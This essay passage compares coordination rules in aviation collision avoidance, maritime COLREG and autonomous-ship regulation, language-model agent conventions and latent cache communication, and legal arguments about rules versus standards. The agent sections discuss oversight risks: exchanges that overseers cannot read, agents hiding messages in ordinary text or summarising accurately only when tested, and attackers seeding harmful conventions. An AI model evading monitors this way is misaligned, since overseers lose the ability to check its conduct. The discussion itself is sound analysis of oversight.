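The written rules did not settle whether pilots should follow TCAS or the controller when the two conflicted. FlightGlobal's *Only the crew of 757 involved in Ueberlingen collision avoids criticism* reports that Germany's accident investigators, the BFU, found international guidance on responding to TCAS advisories ambiguous, and that national regulators and manufacturers had interpreted it differently. MiGFlug's *Überlingen*, an account on a company blog, adds that the pilots' guide to TCAS called it a "back-up" to air traffic control, which a crew could reasonably take to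 mean that the controller had the final say.

In *Case Study DHL 611 & Bashkirskie Avialinii 2937* (2012), Albright describes a similar near-collision over Japan, 17 months before the collision over Germany, when a trainee controller's instruction conflicted with a TCAS advisory. The two aircraft had 677 people on board. Under American rules, pilots were already supposed to follow TCAS in such a conflict, but those rules did not apply to the Russian crew over Germany.

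According to MiGFlug, the BFU recommended resolving the ambiguity in favour of TCAS. Under today's rule, pilots follow a TCAS advisory even if a controller has told them something else, and once they report this, the controller stops giving them instructions to keep them clear of other aircraft.

Under this public rule, pilots need to know whom to obey, but not how the computer reached its answer. The rule also briefly gives a machine priority over a human overseer. This is reasonable because the two computers have coordinated opposite directions, while the controller may not yet know that either crew has received an advisory. People exercise their control earlier, when they set the penalties, test the system and decide whether to approve it.

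A better algorithm could also have helped. Kochenderfer and colleagues explain that the aircraft would have missed each other if TCAS had detected that the Tupolev was descending and reversed the Boeing's advisory to a climb. Engineers later changed the logic for such cases. EUROCONTROL's 47 per cent safety gain for ACAS Xa applies to encounters where one pilot ignores an advisory, so optimisation helped most in those simulations when someone broke the rule. Fewer needless advisories may also make pilots more likely to follow the rule, since pilots who hear many false alarms may stop trusting the advisories.

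### Approving a table that nobody can read through

Regulators cannot check millions of numbers by eye, so they judge how the system behaves. The developers of ACAS X alternated between tuning and testing it for 15 months. For the airliner version, they flew 279 scripted encounters and then evaluated it for nine months on flights across the United States. Standards committees that included regulators, manufacturers, and pilots' and controllers' unions discussed the results. The published standard contains the logic as computer code, so outsiders can run their own tests.

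A simple rule can also be used to test a complicated system. Researchers have compressed the ACAS X table into neural networks, which are even harder to read. Katz and colleagues describe software that can check whether such a network satisfies a stated property in every case the property covers. For example, if both aircraft are flying level and the other one is below, any advisory must point upwards. A pilot could understand that property without knowing anything about the network.

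Aviation authorities have accepted the optimised system. New European rules allowing ACAS Xa as an alternative to TCAS were due to take effect on 10 March 2025, according to Aviacionline's *EU Updates Air Transport Regulations to Allow Advanced Collision Avoidance Systems*. It is less certain how widely airlines use it. Undated slides from the US regulator, the FAA, record that nobody had applied for certification under the first American standard, which took effect in 2020. But according to a 2026 opinion piece from the International Federation of Airworthiness, the system is already on commercial aircraft. The ATM Master Plan schedules full operation in Europe for the end of 2035, 27 years after development began.

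The setting is also unusually favourable, because most encounters involve only two aircraft and airline pilots train for them. In the United States, private and other general-aviation aircraft collide in mid-air about once in every 4 million flight hours, compared with once in 650 million for jet airliners worldwide. Katz and colleagues attribute the difference partly to the lack of collision avoidance equipment in small aircraft, and also to crowded airports and reliance on pilots seeing one another. Pedestrians have neither the equipment nor the training, so a city could not simply copy the arrangement at a road crossing.

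### Giving way at sea

Ships' officers usually have minutes to avoid a collision, and they coordinate largely by watching how other ships move. The International Regulations for Preventing Collisions at Sea of 1972, known as COLREG, set out who should do what. For two ships under engine power that can see each other, the main rules are:

- A ship that overtakes another keeps clear of it.
- Two ships that meet head-on both turn to starboard, which is to the right.
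- If their paths cross, the ship that has the other on its starboard side gives way and, if possible, avoids passing in front.

The other ship in a crossing must hold its course and speed unless it becomes clear that the first ship is not giving way. The first ship, which must give way, can then predict where the other will be. If the other ship turned aside instead, it might steer into the path of the ship trying to avoid it.

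A change of course or speed should also be large enough for the other ship's crew to notice readily by eye or on radar, and officers should avoid a series of small changes. A large change makes it clear what the officers intend, much as a robot arm makes its target clear by swinging wide of the wrong cup.

A turn large enough for other ships to notice can cause more delay than a gentle one. Suppose a ship travelling at 15 knots wants to shift one nautical mile sideways before it passes another, and then return to its line. If it turns by 30 degrees, it sails 2 nautical miles out and 2 back, and loses about 129 seconds. If it starts much earlier and turns by only 5 degrees, it sails 11.5 miles out and 11.5 back, and loses about 21 seconds. A planner that minimises delay would choose the gentle turn because it saves about 108 seconds. But an officer on the other ship might not notice that turn,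 conclude that nobody was giving way, and make a turn that conflicts with it.

Designers of autonomous ships can handle this trade-off by adding a penalty for breaking the rules to the planner's score. If the score counts seconds of delay, the planner would still choose the gentle, inconspicuous turn at any penalty below 108. Alternatively, designers can exclude every manoeuvre that breaks the rules and optimise among the rest. Exclusion gives other ships more assurance that the rules will be followed, but it needs an exception, because COLREG allows a ship to depart from the rules to avoid immediate danger.

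### Programming good seamanship

COLREG is public, but parts of it are hard to turn into code. It requires officers to act "in ample time" and with regard to "good seamanship", and it makes them responsible for neglecting precautions that ordinary seamen would take. A programmer has to turn these phrases into numbers. If ample time is defined as 12 minutes before a collision, two ships meeting head-on at 15 knots each would have to act when they are 6 nautical miles apart. That might suit the open ocean, but in a busy strait a ship using that threshold would be manoeuvring almost constantly.

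The rules for two ships can also conflict when there are three. A ship may have to give way to one on its starboard side while holding its course for another on its port side. It cannot do both, and COLREG leaves the decision to the officer's judgement. An optimiser can help here because it can compare many manoeuvres against all the nearby ships at once. The manoeuvre it chooses still has to make sense to the officers on those ships, who expect the ship to follow the ordinary rules as far as it can.

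The vague phrases in COLREG have a purpose. BMT's *Maritime Autonomous Ship Systems*, which introduces a guide to COLREG for developers, points out that mariners use the regulations to prevent collisions and lawyers use them to apportion blame. A court can take months to decide what a good seaman would have done in a particular fog. If programmers replace a vague phrase with a fixed distance, the ship's behaviour becomes easier to check, but the ship could keep to that distance and still act in a way a court would call bad seamanship.

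### The new code for autonomous ships

In May 2026, the International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, adopted the *International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships (MASS Code)* (2026). It took effect on 1 July for cargo ships and is voluntary for now. Under the code, autonomous ships should follow COLREG like other ships and have no privilege over conventional ones, so other crews do not have to learn separate rules for them.

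The code leaves the technology open, but its demands go beyond outward behaviour:

- Every ship should have a human master who is responsible for it and can intervene. The master may be on shore.
- Crew or remote operators should be able to understand what the system reports and override it. The navigation override should be simple, immediate and independent of the system it controls.
- The software should be "transparent and explainable", so that the relevant staff have an appropriate understanding of it.
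- The ship should keep records for at least 30 days, in enough detail to reconstruct its automated decisions.

It is unclear how strictly authorities will interpret the demand for explainable software. If staff must be able to explain every choice step by step, a large table or neural network might not qualify. If they only need to understand how engineers built and tested the software and where its limits are, something like the ACAS X table could qualify. The code also sets no numerical standards for good seamanship. For example, it says decisions to change course should be "timely", and national authorities will have to judge what that means for each ship they approve.

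Crewless cargo ships are still few, so there is little operating experience to show whether the arrangement works. IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships operating with little or no human crew* (2026) describes plans for an experience-gathering phase, with a framework due for discussion in December 2026. IMO expects to adopt a mandatory code by July 2030 and bring it into force in January 2032. Several national delegations called that timetable unrealistic and suggested 2036 instead, according to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session* (2026). Developers may replace crewless ships' navigation software many times before the code takes effect, while the ships around these vessels still rely on rules from 1972.

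## Language-model agents coordinating with one another and with people

A ship's officer can rely on rules that other crews already know, but agents built on language models, which are programs that learn from huge amounts of text to produce more of it, often meet without any such rules. They can talk in ordinary language and develop conventions of their own. Engineers have also recently connected agents so that they exchange internal numbers, which can work better than words, but nobody can read them.

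### How a population settles on a word

*Emergent social conventions and collective bias in LLM populations* (Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli, 2025) tested whether language-model agents can form a convention with nobody in charge. In the main experiment, 24 copies of one model met in random pairs, and each agent picked a name from a list of ten letters. Both agents gained 100 points if their names matched and lost 50 if they did not. Each agent could remember only its last five meetings and was not told that it belonged to a group.

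Most pairs failed to agree at first, but with three of the four models tested, the whole group had agreed on one letter by the 15th round. Groups of up to 200 agents also agreed, at a similar pace. The experiment closely follows one in which Centola and Baronchelli had people name a pictured face.

All the letters were equally good, yet groups settled on some far more often than others. When agents could choose from the whole alphabet, they always settled on A, because each agent already preferred it. The pattern is harder to explain in games with only two letters, Q and M, where an agent with no history picked M about half the time but groups still tended to settle on M.

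The bias came from how agents reacted to mixed experience. Agents built on Meta's Llama 3.1 almost always kept a letter that had just worked and dropped one that had just failed. After failing with both letters, they returned to M more readily than to Q. An agent that had tried M first and Q second went back to M 85 per cent of the time, whereas one that had tried them in the opposite order went back to Q only 45 per cent of the time. Small differences like this grow because agents repeat whatever has succeeded.

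An overseer who tested a single agent would therefore not foresee which convention the group would choose, although anyone could read the convention once the group had chosen it, and it could be easy to follow.

Ashery and colleagues also tested how firmly a convention holds. After a group had settled on one letter, they added agents that always used the other. The share needed to convert everyone ranged from 2 per cent, or one agent in a group of 48, to 67 per cent, depending on the model and on which letter the group had started with. Experiments with people have found a threshold of about 25 per cent. Some groups built on Llama 3.1 gave up the weaker letter even when no such agents were added.

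A standards body might use this effect by getting a few agents to follow a published rule so that the rest adopt it. An attacker could do the same with a harmful rule. Either would have to test the specific model to learn how many agents it would take. The study did not test groups that mix different models, and the models it used date from 2023 and 2024.

### Conventions between people and models

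People who talk repeatedly about the same things soon invent short names for them. In *LLMs and people both learn to form conventions*, Jones, Lombardi and colleagues (2026) tested whether OpenAI's GPT-5 does this too. One partner described a tangram, a figure made from simple geometric shapes, and the other picked it out of a grid. They swapped roles after each round, and every pair went through the same ten figures five times.

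| | Two people | Two copies of GPT-5 | A person and GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct picks, first time through | 81% | 56% | 54% |
| Correct picks, by the end | 93% | 99% | About 70% |
| Words per description, first time through | 20 | 58 | In between |
| Words per description, by the end | 6 | 56 | About 30 |

People mostly described the figures with comparisons, such as "the ice skater". GPT-5 mostly listed shapes and angles, and it often did not adopt a short name that a human partner proposed. When GPT-5 described a figure to a person, it was no more likely to reuse its earlier wording if that wording had worked than if it had failed.

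In a second experiment, Jones and colleagues instructed GPT-5 to use short comparisons and to shorten them as the game went on. Its descriptions became as brief as people's, but pairs of a person and GPT-5 still picked the right figure much less often than pairs of people. Two copies of GPT-5 with the same instructions coordinated well using short descriptions, so brevity was not the obstacle. Jones and colleagues suggest that partners need to see the figures in similar ways from the start. People also had trouble noticing that their partner was a poor match, and 59 per cent of those who played with the instructed version thought it was human.

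These results weaken the case for the compromise that allows agents any inner workings as long as what they show is simple. GPT-5 wrote all its messages in plain English, and people still struggled to coordinate with it. Readable messages help an overseer who reviews a transcript, but a partner who has to act on them needs more than readability. The participants were students, though, and GPT-5 ran at a low reasoning setting, so a different model or setting might do better.

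It is also unclear whether the two copies of GPT-5 had formed conventions. *Aligned but Not Partner-Specific* (Wang, Mishra and colleagues, 2026) compared 45 pairs of GPT-5 agents with recordings of 42 human pairs playing a similar game. The agents succeeded in 95 per cent of rounds and the people in almost all. The published totals work out to about 129 words a round for the agents and about 21 for the people.

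The researchers then built artificial pairs by matching a round from one real pair with a round from another pair that was describing the same shape at a similar stage. If partners invent private names, wording should match less in the artificial pairs than in the real ones. For people it did, and the difference grew over time. For the agents there was no detectable difference, because they were copies of one model and used the same words.

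Jones and colleagues did not make this comparison, so the matching words they recorded may have the same cause. But their agents also improved from 56 to 99 per cent, which suggests they learned something during the game. In both studies, copies of GPT-5 could succeed with long descriptions and no pressure to shorten them.

A full transcript in English suits an overseer, but the agents use about six times as many words as people. Developers who pay for each word have a reason to shorten the messages, but shorter messages need not become a private code. Jones and colleagues cite work by Vaduguru and colleagues in which training rewarded a model for both success and brevity, and the resulting conventions worked with human listeners.

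### Agents that meet for the first time

Copies of one model can rely on having learned the same things. *Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* tested agents from different developers on the cat-and-dog game that Hu and colleagues used to explain off-belief learning. Alice can use a light to tell Bob which animal it is, which works only if they share a code, or she can remove the barrier blocking Bob's view for a guaranteed 5 points.

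The agents were instructed to aim for high scores with unfamiliar partners, yet they averaged well below 5. In one failed game, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, playing Alice, reasoned that a lit bulb would usually mean a cat, though it had already noted that there was no inherent reason to prefer one meaning. OpenAI's GPT-5.2, playing Bob, decided that the natural meaning was a dog. Some other models turned the light on whichever animal they saw, so Bob could learn nothing from it.

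More capable models did not reliably do better. Two small models, Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3-32B, usually removed the barrier, but several much larger ones did not. More reasoning helped Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the safe option, but the newer GPT-5.6 Sol chose it far less often than GPT-5.2.

Models performed worse when told that their partner was an identical copy. GPT-5.2 went from removing the barrier about 75 per cent of the time to about 5 per cent, and otherwise turned on the light regardless of the animal. It behaved as if it shared an obvious code with its copy, though no such code existed.

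The researchers also had models write complete programs for playing the game. Many of these programs used alphabetical order to decide which signal meant which animal. That fails if one developer works in German, where *Hund* (dog) comes before *Katze* (cat).

The proposed remedy is a short written principle that all developers add to their agents' instructions. The first version, written by hand, is an instruction to avoid arbitrary signals. Agents given this version consistently removed the barrier, and they failed less often in six of nine games for Grok 4.1 Fast and in five of nine for GPT-5.2.

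The researchers then had language models search for a better principle. The result is about two-thirds shorter than the hand-written version and begins, "Prefer actions that would still be reasonable under several plausible partner interpretations". In tests with Grok 4.1 Fast, this optimised public rule outperformed the hand-written one.

The rule still earns only 5 points in this game, whereas partners who shared a code would earn 10. In games where agents had time to work out a convention together, the hand-written version made them keep choosing the safe option instead. The principles also helped the agents that wrote programs much less. The researchers prefer too much caution to confident misunderstanding, which is reasonable for first meetings but less so for agents that will work together for months.

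### Passing numbers instead of words

Agents under one company's control need not meet as strangers, and they need not use words. To see how, it helps to know how a language model reads. It handles text in tokens, which are words or parts of words. For each token, every layer of the network computes two lists of numbers, a key and a value. When the model processes a new token, the layer compares another list, the query q, with each stored key kᵢ and takes a weighted average of the values vᵢ:

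output = Σ wᵢvᵢ, where wᵢ is proportional to exp(q · kᵢ), apart from a scaling constant.

The model keeps the keys and values so that it does not have to compute them again. This store is the key-value cache.

Normally, agent A writes a message, and agent B reads it and builds its own cache. *Agent Primitives* (2026) describes a way for B to use A's cache instead. At every layer, the software joins A's cache to the cache of B's opening instructions and renumbers the positions so that they form one sequence. The sum above then includes A's entries, and B continues as if it had already processed everything that A had. Agents can do this directly only if they run the same model, because a different model would not use the numbers in the same way.

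The shortcut saves B from reading and can also preserve information. Suppose A's calculations give "left" a probability of 60 per cent and "right" 40 per cent. If A writes "left", B doesn't learn how close the choice was. A method called CIPHER instead sends an average of the numbers representing both words, weighted by their probabilities.

*Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) describes several other methods. Interlat passes the numbers from the model's last layer. LatentMAS passes the cache from every layer, including reasoning the model never put into words. C2C converts one model's cache for use by another. The paper's own method, KITE, passes the cache from a single layer to send less data.

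*When Latent Agents Lie* (2026) compares text with a full cache on 65 questions, using a small model, Qwen3-4B.

| | Text | Full cache |
|---|---|---|
| Answers exactly right | 23.1% | 33.8% |
| Estimated time | 3.01 s | 2.38 s |
| Estimated computing work, in tokens | 2,475 | 2,279 |
| Cache transferred per question | None | 279 MB |

The cache method was about 21 per cent faster and needed 8 per cent less computing. It answered 22 questions correctly instead of 15. That is a small sample, but the cache consistently beat text in the study's other tests without tampering. Savings may be larger elsewhere. *A Token/KV-Cache Communication Media Selection and Resource Allocation Strategy for Multi-Agent Collaboration* (2026) reports that the design in *Agent Primitives* significantly reduces how many tokens agents use.

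Sending 279 megabytes over a one-gigabit-per-second link takes about 2.2 seconds, more than three times as long as the method saves. Sharing full caches can therefore help agents on the same machine or a very fast connection, but mostly not agents that communicate over the internet.

When agents pass each other a cache instead of text, an overseer still has the original question and the final answer, but she cannot read what passed between the agents. With text, she could search for a customer's name or see where one agent misled another. The cache for one question contains about 140 million numbers, assuming each takes two bytes.

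Agents can gain some of this speed while still exchanging text that people can read. *KVCOMM* (2025) reuses caches for text that several agents share. With three agents, this made the reading stage about 6.7 times faster on average. The total time saved depends on how much of the task is reading. If reading takes 40 per cent of the time, the whole task takes 0.6 + 0.4/6.7, or about 66 per cent as long as before. A fair estimate of what unreadable exchange adds would compare it with text exchange that already uses such short cuts.

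### Letting a search write the rules

An optimiser can also search over written rules, which people can read however they were produced. Agents sometimes write such rules unprompted. In the simulated world of *TerraLingua* (2026), agents left each other written plans and task assignments, and some of their shared systems lasted long enough to shape the behaviour of many agents.

*Evolving Interpretable Constitutions for Multi-Agent Coordination* (Kumar, Saito and colleagues, 2026) optimises the rules themselves. Six agents on a grid of 36 squares gather wood, stone and gems for two building projects. In each of 40 turns, an agent can take one action, such as moving, gathering, depositing, sending a message or attacking. Every ten turns, the simulation removes the agent that has deposited least, so an agent can also survive by holding others back.

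The score combines the share of the projects completed (P), the share of agents surviving (V) and the amount of conflict (C):

S = 0.5P + 0.3V − 0.2C, with a minimum of zero.

The search for better rules worked as follows:

1. A language model receives a set of rules and a report on how well agents did with it, and proposes an improved set.
2. Agents play two games under the new rules.
3. The software keeps promising rule sets in three separate populations, and every five rounds it copies the best from each population to the next.
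4. After at most 30 rounds, the researchers take the rule set with the highest score.

They compared the result with three other sets of rules. The first required agents to sabotage and hoard. The second required them to be helpful, harmless and honest, principles that the AI company Anthropic uses. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, wrote the third in a single attempt.

| Rules | Score | Projects completed | Actions spent on messages and gifts |
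|---|---|---|---|
| Sabotage and hoard | 0 | 26% | 10.2% |
| Helpful, harmless, honest | 0.249 | 30% | 62.2% |
| Single attempt by Claude | 0.332 | 51% | 54.7% |
| Evolved rules | 0.556 | 91% | 0.9% |

The evolved set has seven rules in strict order of priority. The first is to immediately deposit any resource the team needs. Others require agents to move towards whatever the team is shortest of, to broadcast only after finding a square with at least two needed resources, and not to attack unless attacked.

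Agents with the evolved rules spent 98.6 per cent less of their activity on messages and gifts than the helpful, harmless and honest agents did. In an example from Kumar and colleagues, an agent carrying wood used up a turn announcing where it had found the wood when it followed the general principles, but deposited the wood under the evolved rules, as its teammates could predict without a message. Exchanging caches makes communication more efficient, whereas these rules make most of it unnecessary. An overseer has fewer messages to read and can check from the agents' actions whether they follow the rules.

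The experiment did not include an opaque scheme for comparison, but one could have scored at most about 8 per cent higher than the evolved rules. No scheme can score above 0.6, because the simulation removes four of the six agents, and the evolved rules came within 0.044 of that maximum.

The gain of 123 per cent over the human-designed rules is less informative, because those rules are general principles that nobody had adapted to this game. Claude's single attempt is a fairer comparison, but the prompt printed in the paper describes the game without giving the score, and Claude could not revise its rules after seeing them in use. A person with 30 rounds of feedback might also have discovered that agents should deposit first.

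The reported figures also do not quite fit the description of the game. The projects need 300 units, an agent can gather one unit a turn, and after the removals the agents have 180 turns in total. They could not have completed 91 per cent of the projects under those rules, so the simulation must differ from its description. The comparison between rule sets may still hold, since all of them were tested in the same simulation.

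The search does not always succeed. With a single population of rule sets, one of three runs got stuck at a score of 0.255, with agents that mostly sent messages. Kumar and colleagues tested the final rules only in the game that produced them, and they list larger groups and other environments as open questions. A search can produce readable rules for a small task with a clear score, but on a street the designers would first have to decide what the score should measure. Rules tuned so closely to one place might also need rewriting for another.

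### Does efficient signalling have to be unreadable?

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (Schroeder de Witt et al., 2025) raises a basic conflict between efficiency and readability when agents develop their own ways of coordinating. As Reid and colleagues summarise it, the features that would make this coordination efficient, such as compressed signals and role-specific shorthand, also make it harder for people to read. The change can be gradual, and investigators may notice it only when they need a record and cannot interpret it. On the open internet, nobody is responsible for keeping agents' messages readable.

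Cache exchange supports this claim, as does an example that Reid and colleagues take from the documentation of Anthropic's Fable 5. The model tended to produce unreadable reasoning after training had optimised it for performance.

Other evidence suggests that the conflict depends on what designers let the optimiser change. Pairs of GPT-5 agents that had to be brief eventually used names like "leaping dancer", which are short but still English. In Hanabi, agents trained with off-belief learning got almost all the benefit of conventions from hints that build on their literal meaning. The evolved rules improved performance and stayed readable because the search could produce only written rules. Designers don't have this safeguard if they let agents exchange arbitrary numbers.

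One way to make agents' invented messages understandable to people is to translate them. *Automated Semantic Rules Detection (ASRD) for Emergent Communication Interpretation* (2026) presents an algorithm that extracts rules of meaning from such messages. Another way is to train agents to use signals that people can learn, and *Interpretable Emergent Language Using Inter-Agent Transformers* (2025) proposes a network design for this. Karten, Tucker and colleagues (2022) tested this second approach with people in *Interpretable Learned Emergent Communication for Human-Agent Teams*. They limited agents to a fixed set of symbols and had them send messages only some of the time. Human partners learned the symbols faster and better when training had organised them around typical meanings than when each symbol was an arbitrary label.

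A signal between agents may not have a single meaning to translate. *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) studies agents that work in separate environments and can learn to coordinate while interpreting the same signal differently. Suppose that a depot's agent sends "7" whenever a lorry is full, and a shop's agent has learned that "7" means it should call in more staff. This works as long as full lorries keep the shop busy. A translator would render "7" as "lorry full" after studying only the depot, or as "staff needed" after studying only the shop. An overseer would need both translations to foresee what happens when a full lorry goes to a different shop.

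Translating agents' messages also takes time. *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI* (Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov, 2025) describes a risk scenario in which the AI agents running an electricity grid develop their own way of communicating. An engineer facing a spreading blackout could not wait for an analyst to decode the agents' messages, although an investigator could decode them afterwards.

Agents could instead attach a readable summary to each exchange, as Reid and colleagues suggest, but the summary may not match what they exchanged. In the 65-question test, agents answered seven more questions correctly with the cache than with written messages, so the messages left out something useful. A summary of the same length could easily leave it out too. It might still be enough for an overseer who only wants to know whether an agent disclosed private data or agreed on a price.

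Developers could test a summary by giving it to the receiving agent in place of the cache. If the agent then makes a different decision, the summary has left out something that mattered. If this happened in 1 per cent of exchanges, the chance that 300 random checks would all miss it is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent. A few hundred checks with no changed decisions would therefore be fairly good evidence that such omissions are rare.

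*When Does Latent Communication Pay?* (2026) uses a related method to test whether a cache's content matters. The receiver gets a genuine cache from a different case. If performance stays the same, the content cannot explain the benefit.

Neither check would reveal information that has no effect until later, such as a password that one agent passes to another. An agent might also write accurate summaries only when it detects a test. Ordinary text has a similar weakness because, as Reid and colleagues warn, agents may learn to hide messages in normal-looking sentences. But someone reading the actual messages can at least check them for oddities instead of relying only on the agent's account.

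With complete logs, investigators don't have to trust a summary. If they have the original cache and the same version of the model, they can rerun the receiving agent, alter parts of the cache and see what changes its decision. But at 279 megabytes each, a million exchanges would fill 279 terabytes, while a million pages of plain text would take about 3 gigabytes. Companies would also have to keep old versions of their models, because a cache is of little use without the model that produced it.

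## Arguments from accountability, fairness and robustness

A complete log can let an investigator work out why an agent made a decision. Someone who lost out because of it usually wants to know whether the agent had any right to make it, and she needs a standard to judge that by. Lawyers and political theorists argued about such standards long before computers existed. Measurements of speed and safety cannot settle the argument, because it is partly about what people owe one another.

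### Rules that people can plan by

The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Road to Serfdom* (1944) that people can plan their lives only if the authorities act under rules fixed and announced beforehand. He contrasted, for example, publishing a highway code with ordering people where to go. Under the code, travellers choose their own destinations and can foresee what other drivers will do. Hayek added that a rule has to apply even when it seems unjust, because people rely on it to predict what others will do.

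In *The Morality of Law* (1964), the legal philosopher Lon Fuller tells the story of King Rex, who tries to make law and fails in eight ways. Rex decides cases without general rules, keeps his code secret, and makes retroactive laws. His laws are incomprehensible, contradictory or impossible to obey. He changes them constantly and ignores them when he judges cases. Fuller thought that a ruler who failed completely in any one of these ways would have no legal system.

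The radio-run crossing does badly on these tests. A pedestrian cannot learn how it orders the cars, and the operator could change the software every week. But because a program applies the same policy to everyone, the crossing does well on Fuller's last point, where human officials often fail.

People already accept some machines whose decisions they cannot follow, such as the computers that choose which lift answers each call in many office towers. Hardly any passengers object, because the doors and brakes keep them safe whatever the computer decides, and a poor decision wastes only half a minute. Hayek and Fuller were writing about authorities that can coerce people, so their argument applies most strongly to machines that can injure people or that allocate something people need.

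### Contesting a refusal

Suppose a city lets shops book a loading bay between 8 and 9 in the morning, and AI agents make the bookings. Four requests arrive for the same hour. The last column gives the money each shop would save by unloading at the door. All the figures are invented.

| Order of request | Shop | Time needed | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Café | 30 minutes | £30 |
| 2 | Grocer | 30 minutes | £28 |
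| 3 | Pharmacy | 40 minutes | £45 |
| 4 | Florist | 20 minutes | £25 |

Under a public rule of first come, first served, the café and the grocer get the hour and save £58 between them. If the café's agent is refused anyway, the owner can compare her receipt with the public list and point out that the grocer asked later and got a slot. An official can check this in a minute without knowing anything about the other shops. If the café had asked third, the owner would know that the refusal was correct and that she should ask earlier next time.

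An optimiser that maximises total savings chooses the pharmacy and the florist, which fill the hour exactly and save £70. If the café's owner asks why she lost, the accurate answer is that the best schedule that includes her saves only £58. She would have got a slot with a saving of more than £42. She can challenge an error in her own data, but she cannot check the other shops' figures. If the florist withdraws, the best schedule becomes the café and the grocer, and the pharmacy loses its place although its request has not changed.

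The £42 figure is a useful explanation, but it also shows her how to cheat. Her agent could report a saving of £43 tomorrow, and the other agents could do the same. The city would have to verify the figures or charge for the slots.

Fuller discussed problems of this kind in *The Forms and Limits of Adjudication* (1978). He called them polycentric and compared them to a spider's web, in which pulling one strand changes the tension in all the others. He thought courts were badly suited to such problems and that managers or markets usually handled them better. His work supports public rules where people need to plan and complain, but it gives a reason not to judge every allocation by whether one person can contest it in isolation.

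A real dispute in Houston, Texas, had the same structure. The school district rated teachers with a private company's secret statistical program. The district warned that correcting one teacher's data would require rerunning the analysis for the whole district and could change everyone else's scores. In *Houston Federation of Teachers v. Houston Independent School District* (2017), a federal court allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check scores that could get them fired. The district later settled.

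### Protecting people without fixing the method

The city could keep its optimiser and promise that no shop will be refused more than three mornings in a row. The café's owner can then count her refusals, and she has a valid complaint if she is refused a fourth morning in a row. This promise is short and public, but it restricts only the optimiser's results and lets the engineers choose the method.

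The city could go further and have the shops that gain from the optimised schedule compensate those that lose. The schedule saves £12 more than first come, first served. If the pharmacy and the florist pay the café £30 and the grocer £28, the café and the grocer are as well off as under the rule, and the pharmacy and the florist are still £12 better off between them. The scheme works only if the city collects the money and the shops report their savings honestly, and a shop that expects compensation has a reason to exaggerate. Compensation also works much better for late deliveries than for injuries.

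Audits can reveal unfairness that no single shop would notice, such as small shops losing out twice as often as chains. An audit can cover everyone, whereas a right to complain mainly protects people who have the time and confidence to use it. An audit might even show that the simple rule is unfair. When software makes the bookings under first come, first served, the fastest agent can win a slot by a few milliseconds, and a shop with a cheap agent may never get one.

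Even with these protections, the café's owner can't know on Monday whether she will have a slot on Tuesday, so Hayek's argument about planning still stands. Regulators also have to wait for results before they can compare them with a standard, and Waymo's cars had hurt nobody when they broke the rule on closed lanes.

### When rules cost less than standards

Lawyers use "standard" in a narrower sense, for a legal command whose content a court works out after the event. "Drive at no more than 30 miles an hour" is a rule, while "drive at a reasonable speed" is a standard. *Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) compares their costs. Rules typically cost more to write, because somebody has to decide their content in advance. Standards tend to cost more to use, both for people deciding how to act and for whoever judges them later. People are also more likely to do what the law intends if they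 can find out cheaply what it requires.

Rules therefore suit situations that come up often. Suppose a city wants to stop robotaxis blocking traffic. The rule "clear the lane within two minutes" costs £200,000 to research and agree, while the standard "do not block a lane without good reason" costs £20,000. Settling a dispute costs £100 under the rule and £700 under the standard. The rule is cheaper if more than 300 disputes arise before the city has to rewrite it.

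The rule will sometimes give the wrong answer, for example when a car stays where it is to shield an injured cyclist. If this happens in 5 per cent of disputes and does £2,000 of harm each time, the average cost per dispute rises by £100. The rule is then cheaper than the standard only above 360 disputes, assuming the standard always gives the right answer. A city with thousands of robotaxis could reach that number quickly. But few drivers ever meet a rolling police roadblock like the one that confused a Waymo in California, so a standard might be cheaper for those cases.

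Kaplow treats the choice between simple and complex laws as separate from the choice between rules and standards. The ACAS X collision avoidance table works like a very complex rule, because its designers fixed the content before any flight. "Good seamanship" is a standard, even though it is only two words long. A computer can look up an entry in a huge table with almost no computation, so complexity matters little if only machines apply the rule. It matters much more if people have to adjust their behaviour to it, as drivers do at a crossing.

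### Simple measures and bank failures

Another argument for simple rules, which applies even if nobody needs to read them, is that complicated methods depend on estimates that can be badly wrong when data are scarce. *The dog and the frisbee* (Haldane and Madouros, 2012) makes this argument about bank regulation. The title refers to how a dog catches a frisbee without calculating its path, by running at a speed that keeps its angle of gaze to the frisbee roughly constant.

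Regulators want banks to have enough capital, which is money from the owners that can absorb losses. They can measure it in two ways:

leverage ratio = capital / total assets

risk-weighted ratio = capital / Σ wᵢAᵢ

Here Aᵢ is the amount of asset i that a bank holds, and wᵢ is a weight for how risky that asset is. Suppose a bank has £4 billion of capital, £60 billion of government bonds with a weight of zero, and £40 billion of loans with a weight of 100 per cent. Its leverage ratio is 4 per cent and its risk-weighted ratio is 10 per cent.

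The first international agreement on bank capital, in 1988, was 30 pages long and had five risk weights. The 2010 version was 616 pages long, and a large bank might need several million calculations to comply with it. Haldane and Madouros tested whether the extra detail helped predict which banks would fail in the financial crisis.

| | About 100 large global banks | About 8,500 banks in the United States |
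|---|---|---|
| Banks that failed or needed rescue | 37 | 442 |
| Leverage ratio | 1.2 percentage points lower on average in banks that failed | No statistically significant link with failure |
| Risk-weighted ratio | No statistically significant difference | Lower ratio linked with failure |

The simple measure worked better for the most complex banks, and the complex measure for the others, most of which were small. Haldane and Madouros offer two explanations for the American result. Risk may be easier to estimate for small banks, or the leverage ratio may have lost its value as a warning sign because American banks already had to meet a leverage limit, which gave them a reason to buy riskier assets.

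They also tried predicting failures among the American banks from five indicators, including earnings and liquidity. When they fitted this model to 100 banks and tested it on others, it did worse than any single indicator, and even worse than assuming that every bank was equally likely to fail. With 1,000 banks it did better than that assumption, but still worse than liquidity alone.

A traffic example with invented numbers shows how a simple method can be more accurate. A planner wants to estimate the average delay at each of ten crossings. Single measurements at a crossing have a variance of 100, and the true averages have a variance of 4 across crossings. If the planner takes k measurements at each crossing and estimates each one separately, the expected squared error is 100/k. If she uses one overall average for all ten, it is 4 + 10/k. With ten measurements per crossing, the overall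 average is better, with an error of 5 against 10. With 50, separate estimates are better, with an error of 2 against 4.2.

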